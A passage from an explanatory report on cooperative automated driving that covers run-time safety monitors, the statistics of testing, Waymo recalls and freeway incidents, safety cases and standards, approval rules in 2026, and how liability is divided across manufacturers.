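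Before raising its braking limit, a vehicle must send a request to the vehicle behind it, which opens a larger gap if necessary and then confirms. If the request or the confirmation is lost, the old limit stays in force. That limit can therefore still apply after the radio link fails, which is why the 17-meter row above is still based on it. A vehicle can lower its limit without confirmation from the vehicle behind, but it must first have enough space in front.

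In one of Mair and Althoff's simulations, three trucks and two cars agreed on a common limit in about five seconds and then drove closer together. When the leader later braked fully, no vehicles collided. The proof covers lost and delayed messages, but in the vehicle model, brakes respond at once, apart from a small error. The tests by Alan and colleagues suggest that trucks would need a larger allowance.

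### Too much caution and broken assumptions

A gap of 78 meters at 25 m/s is 3.1 seconds, more than twice the 1.4 seconds that human drivers leave on average. Other drivers will move into it, and each time the ego vehicle will have to slow down to restore the distance. Mair and Althoff reduce this problem by giving the ego vehicle four seconds to recover after another vehicle cuts in. During that time, they initially assume that the other vehicle will brake no harder than 1 m/s². This makes the ride smoother but puts the ego vehicle at risk if the other driver brakes hard immediately after cutting in.

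Another way to reduce caution is to learn how each driver behaves. In *Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) start with an estimate of how sharply a driver might brake, accelerate or steer, and enlarge it whenever the driver exceeds it. They report more efficient and comfortable driving in simulations and real-world experiments. However, the estimate never shrinks, so learning cannot make the vehicle less cautious if the estimate starts at the worst case. If it starts smaller, the guarantee does not cover the first time a driver exceeds it, which may happen in an emergency.

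RSS has a similar limit. Pek and Althoff criticize it for assuming that others follow common-sense rules, but their own method assumes that others drive legally. Pek and colleagues relax this assumption by dropping a rule for any road user seen breaking it. For example, the monitor might first assume that no one will enter a lane against its direction of travel. Once a car does so, the monitor accounts for the possibility that it will continue, but the first violation may leave too little time to stop.

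These methods therefore cannot rule out every collision. Pek and Althoff state that if one still happens, they can show that someone else broke a traffic rule. This guarantee helps assign blame, but it does not protect passengers from a reckless driver. It also depends on the limits assumed for other vehicles. The BMW tests assumed that they would brake at no more than 5 m/s². From 13.9 m/s, a car that brakes at 8 m/s² stops in 7 meters less than one that brakes at 5 m/s², without necessarily breaking any law.

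### Errors that reach both planner and monitor

If a camera misses a motorcycle and both the planner and the monitor use the same list of objects, the monitor will approve a plan to drive into it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues recommend that at least two independent systems be able to detect any object. If each misses one object in 1,000, independently of the other, both miss the same object once in a million. But if fog or glare blinds both in one case out of 10,000, they miss the same object about 100 times as often. A second camera adds little protection against fog or glare, while radar may add more because it fails under different conditions.

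False information in shared messages can mislead both the planner and the safety monitor. The monitor in *Decentralized Merging Control of Connected and Automated Vehicles to Enhance Safety* (2025) uses the positions and speeds that other vehicles broadcast, which lets it account for vehicles hidden from view but leaves it vulnerable to false positions. A false braking limit would be even more dangerous, because the follower's sensors cannot measure how hard the leader can brake until it does. Short gaps therefore require both a valid signature on the message and evidence that the sender's brakes and software will keep to the stated limit.

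### Safe stops that block the road

Two vehicles can each make a safe decision to stop and still block each other. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *CoSafe*, measured this on 46 simulated routes with two to eight automated vehicles each. They compared no monitor, a separate monitor in each vehicle, and their own system, in which a roadside unit checks all the vehicles' plans together:

| Driving software | Collisions: none, separate, roadside | Deadlocks: none, separate, roadside |
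|---|---|---|
| TCP | 21, 10, 2 | 4, 6, 1 |
| UniAD | 142, 25, 12 | 9, 18, 2 |
| VAD | 133, 26, 6 | 1, 16, 5 |

Separate monitors prevented many collisions but increased deadlocks with all three kinds of software. The roadside unit resulted in fewer collisions and deadlocks than separate monitors, although VAD still had more deadlocks than it did with no monitor. Wang and colleagues attribute most of the remaining failures to imperfect perception.

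The unit replaces only the plans it considers unsafe. When two vehicles with unsafe plans need the same space, it generally gives priority to the one that would get there first, then keeps that order so the vehicles do not keep changing plans. Part of its advantage comes from combining what several vehicles and the roadside sensors detect. Coordinating the replacement plans also matters. In a TCP test where each vehicle received its own best replacement plan regardless of the others, there were nearly four times as many collisions as without a monitor.

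The system cannot tell a vehicle to reverse, so it stops every vehicle if no forward movement is safe. That would not have cleared the street in Austin if one car had to back up. If a replacement plan is lost in transmission, the vehicle continues with the plan that just failed the roadside unit's safety check. Keeping a separate monitor in each vehicle would cover that case, while the roadside unit sets the order in which vehicles move.

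## How much testing would show that a planner is safe

The proof behind a safety monitor holds only under its assumptions, so engineers also need tests with imperfect sensors, brakes and drivers. The cooperative planners MUACP and DRLACP each completed all 20 of their three-vehicle simulation runs, but 20 runs are too few to reveal rare failures that would still happen far too often on a public road.

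### What 20 successful runs can show

If a planner fails with probability p in each independent run, the chance of n runs without a failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. For 20 runs, it is 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or 13.9%. A planner that failed in about one lane change out of seven would therefore still have a 5% chance of a perfect score. For larger samples, the bound is close to 3/n:

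| Runs | Upper bound with no failures | Upper bound with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 21.6% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.16% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 0.0016% |

Showing that fewer than 0.001% of lane changes fail would take about 300,000 runs without a failure. In the DRLACP paper, Zhang and colleagues apply their example limit of 0.001% to each pair of vehicles at each time step, so with three pairs and 100 steps, a planner could meet the limit and still fail in up to 0.3% of lane changes. Showing that the failure rate is below 0.3% would still take about 1,000 runs without a failure.

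A computer could simulate this many runs. At DRLACP's reported 0.0066 seconds per step, planning 300,000 runs of 100 steps for one vehicle would take about 55 hours, plus the time the simulator needs. But repeating one lane change on one straight road puts an upper bound on the failure rate for that lane change only, however many runs there are.

### Comparing two planners

Fisher's exact test gives the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. In both studies, the single-vehicle planner succeeded in 17 of 20 runs, compared with 20 of 20 for the new planner. If the choice of planner made no difference, the three failures could fall anywhere among the 40 runs. The chance that all three would fall in the single-vehicle planner's half is

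(20 × 19 × 18) / (40 × 39 × 38) = 0.115

Including the opposite result, with all three failures in the other half, doubles the probability to 0.23. A difference this large would occur by chance nearly a quarter of the time, so it is weak evidence that the new planners are better.

The six-vehicle results for MUACP are stronger. It succeeded 19 times, compared with 13 for the older cooperative planner (two-sided p-value 0.04) and 11 for the single-vehicle planner (0.008). But Zhang and colleagues made four such comparisons, which raises the chance that at least one looks convincing by luck. A common correction divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by four, giving 0.0125. The comparison with the single-vehicle planner still meets that threshold, but the one with the older cooperative planner doesn't.

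Researchers need about 140 runs of each planner to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 95% and 85%.

### Counting miles

The same calculation works for miles on the road. In the RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock concluded that automated vehicles would need to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports one of RAND's figures, which is that vehicles would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. That distance is 3 divided by the rate.

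RAND expected that existing fleets would need tens or even hundreds of years to drive such distances. Waymo's vehicles have since driven about 270 million miles without a driver, but they used many versions of the software. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) warns that common statistical models assume a constant failure rate and independent miles, which may not hold when the software or environment changes. Suppose a fleet drives 20 million miles between updates without a death. If only miles with the current version count, they can show at most that the death rate is below 15 per 100 million miles, which is far above RAND's target.

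Testers also need to decide in advance how to treat a failure. In the simple calculation, one failure raises the number of runs needed for a 0.001% bound from 300,000 to about 474,000. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) compares four conservative ways to assess a software classifier. All four require the same number of correct classifications if there are no failures. After one failure, one of them can never again give 95% confidence, however many correct classifications follow.

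### Scenarios chosen in advance

Scenario-based testing puts a vehicle into situations that matter, such as a sudden cut-in, instead of waiting for them to happen. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, compare this to a driving test. They argue the testing should include routine situations as well as extreme ones, citing a study in which more than 90% of automated-vehicle crashes involved no unusual road conditions or dangerous behavior beforehand.

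The cut-in tests varied the distance and relative speed of the other car, using 11,701 examples from recorded traffic. Each case was graded by how hard the automated vehicle had to brake to avoid a collision, and the tests included more of the difficult cases. Each case ran three times, and a collision in any run meant failing that situation.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, applied the test to Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system. It passed 6 of 14 situations. These are some of the results:

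| Situation | Cases | Runs with a collision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another car cuts in | 36 | 0% | Pass |
| Pedestrian at a crosswalk | 50 | 0% | Pass |
| Left turn across oncoming traffic | 91 | 2.6% | Fail |
| Merging into a roundabout | 40 | 6.7% | Fail |
| Oncoming vehicle enters the lane | 51 | 71.2% | Fail |
| Pedestrian crosses away from a crosswalk | 33 | 78.8% | Fail |

The failures show engineers what to fix, but the passes are weaker evidence. Even if all 108 cut-in runs were independent, the upper bound on the collision rate in such cases would be 2.7%. Autoware also overreacted in 81% of these runs, so a test that counted only collisions would have missed behavior that could endanger the car behind.

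### Making rare dangers common

Importance sampling estimates how often rare failures happen without simulating every uneventful mile. The simulator makes dangerous events more frequent than they are in traffic, then reduces the weight of each resulting crash to compensate. If P(x) is the probability of event x in real traffic and Q(x) is its probability in the test, each crash counts as

w(x) = P(x) / Q(x)

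Suppose a dangerous cut-in occurs in one merge out of 10,000, and the planner crashes in 10% of those cases and no others. The true crash rate is one in 100,000 merges. If the simulator includes the cut-in in half of its tests, 1,000 tests should produce about 50 crashes. Each crash has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimated rate is 50 × 0.0002/1,000, which is also one in 100,000. Ordinary sampling would need about five million merges for the same precision.

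The estimate's accuracy depends on P. If dangerous cut-ins occur in one merge out of 1,000, ten times the rate in P, the estimated crash rate is ten times too low. An event that the simulator never generates adds nothing to the estimate, even if it is common on the road.

Liu and colleagues used this method to test Autoware in a simulated version of Mcity, a test facility at the University of Michigan. They estimated that Autoware crashed 3.01 times per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. They also found that it stopped unexpectedly at certain roundabouts, and its developers fixed the problem.

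To check the simulator, Liu and colleagues compared its crash rate for human drivers with Michigan crash records. The simulator produced 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in the records, and it also reproduced the mix of crash types. This is good evidence that it models ordinary traffic accurately, but not that it models how people respond to automated vehicles. An error of a few percent in the human crash rate would hardly affect the conclusion about Autoware, though it might matter for a planner almost as safe as a human driver.

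### What simulation leaves out

A simulator's sensor errors are often simpler than real ones. In MUACP's 20-run comparison, for example, no position error could exceed 1 meter along either axis, and no vehicle could go undetected. On a real road, glare or a parked truck can cause an error that lasts several seconds. If a simulator draws a new error at every step, the errors partly cancel out, and the planner looks safer than it is.

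Failures can also share a cause. According to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), a San Francisco blackout in December 2025 knocked out traffic signals and cellular networks together. Suppose each fails for one hour a year. A simulator that treated the failures as independent would produce both at once for only one hour in about 8,760 years. Treating lost radio messages as independent would likewise make it look almost impossible for all the vehicles in a platoon to lose contact at once.

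People may also adapt to automated vehicles, for example by cutting in more often if they learn that these vehicles always make room. In the example above, an increase from one dangerous cut-in per 10,000 merges to one per 1,000 would raise the crash rate tenfold, even if the software stayed the same. Recordings made before such vehicles were common cannot show this change, so testers have to keep comparing their simulator with current traffic.

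### From the test track to the road

Hardware tests, which connect a vehicle's real computer and radio to a simulated road, can expose slow calculations and late messages. Track tests add real tires, brakes and sensors, so they can reveal problems such as the brake errors in the truck tests described earlier.

Track testing is too slow to estimate how often rare failures occur. Liu and colleagues tested a Tesla Model 3 on a track in two situations, one with another vehicle and one with a vulnerable road user, and it passed both at several levels of risk. They also tested a Lincoln running Autoware and found that it needed to do more to avoid dangerous situations. They describe these tests as a feasibility demonstration. Such tests are mainly useful for checking whether the simulator predicts what a real vehicle does.

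Testing on public roads in stages then exposes the system to real traffic while limiting the possible harm. A company might start with a safety driver on a few streets, then add vehicles, roads and weather conditions. If the first stage covers 100,000 miles without a collision, the upper bound on the collision rate is 3 per 100,000 miles. At that rate, a second stage of a million miles could have about 30 collisions, and one of 100,000 miles about 3. This calculation assumes the same conditions in both stages, but new roads can introduce new dangers.

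### Why single-vehicle tests do not add up

Two vehicles can each pass every test alone and still fail together, for example if each waits for the other to move. With five manufacturers, there are 5 × 4/2 = 10 pairs to test. Including these pairs, there are 2⁵ − 1 − 5 = 26 possible mixes of two or more manufacturers, since each may be present or absent. There are more cases if the tests also distinguish which vehicle asks to merge and which has to make room.

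An update from one manufacturer changes 4 of the pairs and 15 of the mixes. At 300,000 runs per mix, retesting all 15 would take 4.5 million runs for just one type of maneuver. If every manufacturer has two software versions on the road during a rollout, the number of pairs from different manufacturers rises from 10 to 40. A shared protocol and a standard set of simulated partners could reduce the work but would not reveal every conflict between real planners.

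Road experience builds up slowly for pairs of manufacturers whose vehicles rarely meet. If one manufacturer's vehicles make up 1% of traffic and are randomly distributed, another manufacturer's vehicles will drive directly behind one for about 10,000 of every million miles. A good overall safety record may therefore include very little experience of the two interacting.

Many cars can also overload a service that works well for one, and a test of one car at one dark traffic signal would not reveal this. Waymo's *autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat dark signals as four-way stops but sometimes ask staff for confirmation. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals during the blackout, but a spike in requests created a backlog. Suppose 150 requests arrive each minute and staff can answer 60. After ten minutes, 900 are waiting, and a new request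 takes 15 minutes to reach the front.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which draws partly on Waymo's own figures, reports that the 829 Waymos in the outage area had 1,593 stoppages of more than two minutes. In 96% of these, the car eventually continued without anyone retrieving it. A stopped Waymo delayed one ambulance by 40 minutes. The agency cautions that its records cannot fully separate the effects of the stopped cars from those of the outage.

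Some of the robotaxis were blocking one another. Smith points out in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that clearing such a jam may require moving particular vehicles first, which is difficult if the system treats each vehicle as independent.

### When the whole fleet has the same fault

Vehicles with identical software avoid some conflicts between manufacturers, but they can all make the same mistake, as a driver's video from San Francisco appears to show. Herger (2026), in *Double Parked Box Truck Confuses 20+ Waymos*, reported that 23 Waymos were behind a van that had apparently parked in a traffic lane, and that a double solid line kept them from passing. The post includes no explanation from Waymo, so the cause is uncertain.

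NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the US road-safety regulator, describes a better-documented case. In April 2026, Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix on six occasions. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made changes. On May 18, seven Waymos drove between cones into lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. The software had failed to recognize the construction zone, had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. The recall covered 3,871 vehicles, and Waymo estimated that all of them had the defect.

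Waymo updated the software and began returning to freeways on June 25. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6. Waymo updated the software again on November 6, according to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Three more cars entered closed lanes on November 9. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from these 11 incidents, but it stopped using freeways and recalled 4,488 vehicles. Rivers reported on November 30 that Waymo was still working on a permanent fix.

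Eight incidents in 37 days is about one every 4.6 days. If incidents were independent and the amount of freeway driving stayed the same, Waymo would have needed about two weeks without an incident to show with 95% confidence that the second update had reduced the rate at all, and more than four months to show a tenfold reduction. Even those periods may be too short, because several cars can make the same mistake at one site.

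Shared faults also make a large fleet less informative than its size suggests. If the correlation between any two vehicles' outcomes is r, then n vehicles provide as much information about the average failure rate as

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. With r = 0.5, 23 vehicles at the same obstacle count as about two.

Communication could stop some repeated failures. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) describes how two of the company's cars hit the same towed pickup truck a few minutes apart in Phoenix. The truck was facing backward at an angle, and the software predicted its motion incorrectly. A warning from the first car might have helped the second avoid the truck, but only if the warning made the second car more cautious, because its software was just as likely to misjudge the truck.

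### What a fair trial should measure

Both 20-run studies reported a success rate, but this does not distinguish a collision from a vehicle that stops safely and never finishes its lane change. It also leaves out harm to other traffic. A fair trial should report at least the following:

| Measure | What to report |
|---|---|
| Collisions | Number and severity per mile and per maneuver, with confidence intervals |
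| Near misses | How often avoiding a collision required hard braking or swerving |
| Blockages | Number, duration and location, including delays to ambulances and buses |
| Calibration | Predicted probabilities compared with outcomes, separately for weather and message loss |
| Fallback rate | How often cooperation failed, and what happened during the change to fallback |
| Harm to unequipped traffic | Collisions, hard braking and delay among road users without compatible radios |

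The braking needed to avoid a collision is a better measure of near misses than the time gap between vehicles, because it also reflects speed and how quickly the gap is closing. If every gap below one second counted as a near miss, normal platoon driving would count as a constant near miss.

The trial should switch cooperation on and off at random in the same vehicles, so that weather, roads and software are similar in both groups. Recording enough collisions could still take too long. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% reduction from Waymo's rate of about 0.7 injury crashes per million miles, a trial would need about 2.1 billion miles with cooperation and as many without it. That is nearly 16 times the distance in Waymo's crash comparison. Near misses and blockages happen often enough to measure sooner, but researchers would still have to show that fewer near misses mean fewer injuries.

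## Safety cases, approval and responsibility across manufacturers

A safety case states how safe a system should be for a particular use and explicitly links each part of that claim to evidence. Good test results are evidence of safety only if the tests covered the relevant dangers. For a cooperative maneuver, other manufacturers hold some of the evidence.

### A safety case for one merge

Suppose the ego vehicle's manufacturer wants to justify the agreed merge described earlier, in which the follower widens the gap from 40 to 60 meters. Its top claim might be that, on dry highway ramps at up to 25 meters per second, agreed merges lead to no more than one collision per million. With an invented split between sub-claims, the case could look like this:

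| Sub-claim | Collisions allowed per 10 million merges | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Perception: the ego vehicle detects every vehicle in or near the gap | 2 | Miss rates and position errors by distance and lighting |
| Prediction: the plan allows for what nearby drivers do | 3 | Predicted probabilities compared with outcomes on many ramps |
| Messages: no late or false message leads the vehicle into an occupied gap | 1 | Tests with bursts of loss, delays and forged messages |
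| Planner: every trajectory keeps the required distance | 1 | A proof for the run-time monitor, plus brake measurements |
| Fallback: the vehicle can merge later or stop if cooperation fails | 3 | Tests that break off cooperation at each stage |

The allowances add up to ten collisions per 10 million merges, which matches the top claim. Adding them is cautious if failures share a cause, because a collision that belongs in two rows is counted twice. But the total would leave out any type of collision that has no row.

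The fallback needs the most testing. In the densest traffic that Molina-Masegosa and colleagues simulated, about a fifth of coordinated lane changes failed even with intent sharing. If merges failed as often, the fallback would have to lead to a collision in no more than 1.5 of every million uses. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about two million uses without a collision. The tests would have to include heavy traffic and long gaps between messages, since those conditions make cooperation fail.

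The assumption most likely to fail is that the gap will stay open once the follower has agreed to it. The leader may brake, another car may move in, or a software update may change how long the follower waits. The safety case is stronger if it relies on a physical limit instead of the follower's agreement. Suppose the ego vehicle checks the gap with its own sensors just before crossing the line, and the follower, traveling at the same speed, then accelerates at 2 m/s². The follower would need 5.2 seconds to close the 27.5 meters between them. The manufacturer can test on its own whether its vehicle responds in that time. A car cutting in from the far lane could arrive sooner, so the safety case needs separate evidence for that situation.

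### What the standards cover

Existing standards cover much of this case, but each leaves something out:

| Standard | Main requirement | Example in the merge | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Identify hazards from faults in electronics and software, and design safeguards to match the risk | A failed chip freezes the follower's speed reading | A system that works as designed but misjudges the scene |
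| ISO 21448 | Reduce hazards that arise without a fault, from design limits or foreseeable misuse | The predictor mistakes braking for yielding | Faults and deliberate attacks |
| UL 4600 | Build a safety case and keep it up to date | The five sub-claims above | A pass mark for how safe is safe enough |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Analyze threats and manage cybersecurity over the vehicle's life | An attacker forges an acceptance | An honest sender whose message is wrong |
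| ISO/PAS 8800 | Set and verify safety requirements for AI components, including their data | A retrained predictor makes new errors | A numerical safety target, or a test of how different makers' AI systems interact |

ISO/TS 5083, published in 2025, adds guidance on designing and testing a whole automated driving system. IEEE 2846 supplies assumptions about other road users (see safety checks).

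UL 4600 also requires indicators that show whether the safety case's claims still hold on the road. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that indexes papers on vehicle regulation, summarizes a European Commission test of such indicators on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at distinguishing crashes from normal driving, and time to collision scored 0.832. For cooperative merges, a manufacturer could also track how many agreed gaps close early.

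Machine learning makes it harder to keep the safety case current. According to another paper that GlobalAutoRegs summarizes, regulated vehicle systems do not learn continuously on the road. Retraining creates a new version, which the manufacturer has to validate again. This duty does not require other manufacturers to repeat their tests with the new version, even if their cars negotiate merges every day with cars that run it.

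### A group without a manufacturer

ISO 26262 applies to an "item", meaning one or more systems that perform a function of a vehicle. When several companies develop an item, they divide the safety work in a written agreement. A supplier that designs a part before knowing which car will use it lists its assumptions, and the carmaker later checks them. When cars from two rival manufacturers meet briefly on a ramp, no company is responsible for checking the assumptions that each manufacturer made.

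Suppose manufacturer A's safety case assumes that a follower keeps the gap open for five seconds after confirming, but manufacturer B has shown that its cars do so for only three. Both safety cases may be sound, but B's follower can close the gap while A's car still relies on it. Conditional certificates could let the cars detect the mismatch and decline the merge, if both makers define "keeping the gap open" the same way and someone independent has checked B's figure.

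Responsibility is already hard to divide within a single vehicle. The UK and its vehicle approval agency have considered whether a supplier could get approval for a driving system separately from the car. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary of their paper, the difficulties include splitting the requirements, withheld information and unclear legal responsibility. A supplier and a carmaker can settle some of these problems by contract, but that isn't possible for two unrelated cars that meet on the road.

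### Approval in late 2026

In June 2026, a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). One version, UN Regulation No. 185, is for countries that approve vehicles before sale and recognize each other's approvals. The other, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, is for countries to bring into their own law. The official notice from the United Nations (2026), dated July 30, gives countries six months to object to Regulation No. 185, so it will not be in force before the end of January 2027. It will fail if more than a fifth of the parties object. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) had expected the rules to take effect in about a month.

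Both versions require a safety case for the entire driving task. They also require simulation, track and road tests, and monitoring after deployment, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* record that the rules rely more on these elements and on the manufacturer's safety management than on strict pass-or-fail tests. The rules use a competent and careful human driver as the standard of comparison.

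The original rules mostly leave cooperation for later. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS IWG activities for 2026 and beyond* lists "connectivity considerations" among the items they do not address. A new working group is due to start on such items in The Hague on December 7, with final draft amendments due by January 2029. The connectivity item may or may not expand to include joint maneuvers. For now, a manufacturer could include radio messages in its own safety case, but the rules set no test for a maneuver agreed with another manufacturer's vehicle.

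The EU has approved driving systems for fully automated vehicles since 2022, under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), but only in small series of up to 1,500 registrations per vehicle type each year. In March 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) prepared for the lifting of that limit, starting with automated valet parking at up to 30 km/h. One of its tests covers interaction between vehicles, though not negotiation: another vehicle reaches a junction at about the same time as the automated car, which has to respect right of way. The parking system may use roadside sensors, provided their information is available, compatible and secure.

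In the UK, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the government authorise vehicles that can drive themselves safely and legally. Each authorised vehicle must have a company, called the authorised self-driving entity, that is responsible for how it drives. In 2025, the government said it aimed to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027. The Act deals with vehicles individually and sets no separate test for agreements between them.

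The US government does not approve vehicles before sale. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, and NHTSA has studied how 81 of those standards apply to automated vehicles. The global regulation does not change this by itself, because each country decides through its own process which parts to adopt, as NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains. NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance. GlobalAutoRegs lists possible chapters for it, including ones on safety cases, work zones and remote assistance, but none on cooperation between vehicles. States decide who may operate on their roads, so a robotaxi company in California needs state permits.

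China has gone furthest toward binding national rules. Its standard GB 44721-2026 applies to new vehicle types from July 1, 2027, and to all types a year later, according to GlobalAutoRegs. It covers Level 3 systems, which can hand control back to a human, and Level 4 systems, which need no human fallback. If a system can't continue, it should aim to stop at the roadside without obstructing traffic. Xinhua's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026) reported that manufacturers must run simulation, field and road tests. TechNode lists topics including driving tasks, remote assistance and communication with users, but not agreements between vehicles. China's new standards for roadside computers and V2X security certificates are only recommendations, according to Newly Possible's *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*.

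None of the five systems therefore appears to require a test of a maneuver that vehicles from different manufacturers agree by radio.

### Regulators acting after deployment

On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways by adding a restriction to the company's existing deployment and driverless-testing permits, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Paoletto (2026) reported in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that the DMV cited two incidents, including the entry of three cars into closed lanes on Highway 101 described in the previous section.

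The other took place on November 6 on Interstate 280, where highway patrol officers were holding back traffic to clear debris. Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* describes how a Waymo edged toward an opening near the patrol cars until one of them swerved into its path. The restriction will stay until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. The order covered only California, but Waymo's own freeway pause applied to all its markets.

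Hogan reported in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that Waymo's November 20 recalls covered closed freeway lanes and intersections where police or city workers direct traffic by hand. That summer, the federal regulator NHTSA had called robotaxi companies to meetings by the end of July to present solutions, according to Leong (2026) in *NHTSA Slams Self-Driving Cars For Blocking Fire Trucks And Ambulances*.

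The freeway bar and the recalls show that regulators still find and correct important failures after deployment, sometimes before anyone is hurt. None of these cases involved cooperative planning.

### Who could be answerable

Suppose the follower accepts a request, opens the gap and then closes it, and the ego vehicle hits it while merging. Depending on the cause, four parties could be answerable:

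| Party | Possible failure | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Sender: the follower's manufacturer or operator | It broke its promise without a safety reason, or sent a wrong position | Its messages, sensor data and planned trajectory |
| Receiver: the ego vehicle's manufacturer or operator | It did not check the gap, or used an expired message | Its view of the gap and the age of the last message |
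| Roadside operator | It reported an occupied lane as clear, or gave two vehicles the same slot | Sensor data, instructions sent and maintenance records |
| Message provider | It delayed a message, or certified an unauthorized sender | Network delays and certificate records |

One option is to always hold the manufacturer of the receiving vehicle responsible, since an automated vehicle should be able to drive safely without cooperation. The EU's approval rules for valet parking similarly make the manufacturer solely responsible for meeting the requirements, even if third parties help to operate the system. Holding one party responsible gives regulators a clear point of contact, but if the sending vehicle's manufacturer is never liable for broken commitments, it has little reason to make sure its vehicles keep them.

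It seems fairer to divide responsibility by what each party could know. The receiver should answer for anything its sensors could have checked, such as a car already in the gap, and the sender for facts that only it could know, such as its own braking limit. A roadside operator that reports a hidden lane as clear should answer for that report, as a sender would.

A person injured in a crash should not have to wait for compensation while engineers work out the cause. Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer of an automated vehicle that causes a crash while driving itself generally pays the victim first and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible. The EU's new product liability directive applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. It covers software, and if several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim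 the full amount from any of them. It also covers some digital services that a product needs to work, such as traffic data, but not ordinary internet access. A message provider's liability could therefore depend on whether its service counts as part of the car.

### The logs needed to tell

To reconstruct a failed merge, investigators need the messages each vehicle sent and received, with their signatures and times. They also need each vehicle's detected objects, planned trajectory, software version and any switch to fallback. The messages take up little space, since 20 one-kilobyte messages a second fill 600 kilobytes in 30 seconds.

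Establishing what happened requires logs from both vehicles, with clocks that agree closely enough to put events in order. If the ego vehicle has no record of a withdrawal, the follower may never have sent one, or the message may have been lost. Only the follower's log can show which. Suppose that log records a withdrawal at 12.30 seconds, and the ego vehicle's log records that it crossed the line at 12.40 seconds. The withdrawal came first if the clocks agree to within 10 milliseconds, but the order is unknown if they could differ by 150 milliseconds.

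The vehicle with the most useful log may not be involved in the crash. For example, if the follower closes the gap and the ego vehicle swerves into a third car, the follower may drive on and overwrite its data. A shared protocol could prevent this by having every participant save its log when any of them reports a collision or an emergency maneuver. Investigators would also need a lawful way to identify which vehicle sent a message, because vehicles change their certificates to protect privacy.

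Chen and Hynd (2025), in *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, describe the UK's part in specifying which data automated vehicles must store under UN rules for investigating incidents. The stored data must be retrievable through an interface that follows a publicly available standard. For a joint maneuver, the logs would also need a shared maneuver number, so that investigators could match one vehicle's record of the exchange to the other's.

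### Compulsory or voluntary protocols

The main argument for a compulsory protocol is that cooperation is worth little to the first manufacturers that adopt it. Suppose two manufacturers each have 20% of the vehicles on a road, spread at random. Only 8% of neighboring pairs can negotiate if the manufacturers use different protocols, compared with 16% if they share one. A manufacturer that leads the market may still prefer its own protocol, because a shared one would help its rivals. Compulsory rules could also settle ties and limit the one-sided requests described earlier.

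Opponents argue that regulators may choose the wrong technology. In 2017, NHTSA proposed requiring DSRC radios in new cars. In 2020, the US communications regulator gave more than half of the reserved radio band to other uses and decided to phase out DSRC. NHTSA withdrew its proposal in 2023. In Europe, member states blocked V2X rules in 2019 after a dispute over the rules' preference for a Wi-Fi-based radio. A fixed protocol could also preserve a design flaw in millions of cars, and every buyer would pay for equipment that might rarely be near another equipped car at first. If one vehicle in 15 is replaced each year, a third of vehicles would have the radio after five years, but both vehicles would have it in only one neighboring pair in nine.

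Voluntary protocols let companies test competing designs and correct mistakes sooner. They may be enough for a robotaxi company's own fleet, or for two companies whose vehicles often meet on the same streets. They are weaker between companies with little experience of each other, since any company can stop using the protocol, change its version or interpret a message in its own way.

A narrower rule would avoid some of these problems. Regulators could let manufacturers decide whether their vehicles negotiate and which radio they use, but require any vehicle that negotiates to follow common rules on what an acceptance means, when it expires and who gives way in a tie. This would fit the UN working group's instruction to keep its proposals performance-based and technology-neutral. Two cars might still be unable to exchange messages because their radios are incompatible. Solving that would require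 a common radio or a service that relays messages between networks. A relay service would add delay and another party that could be responsible when a maneuver fails.
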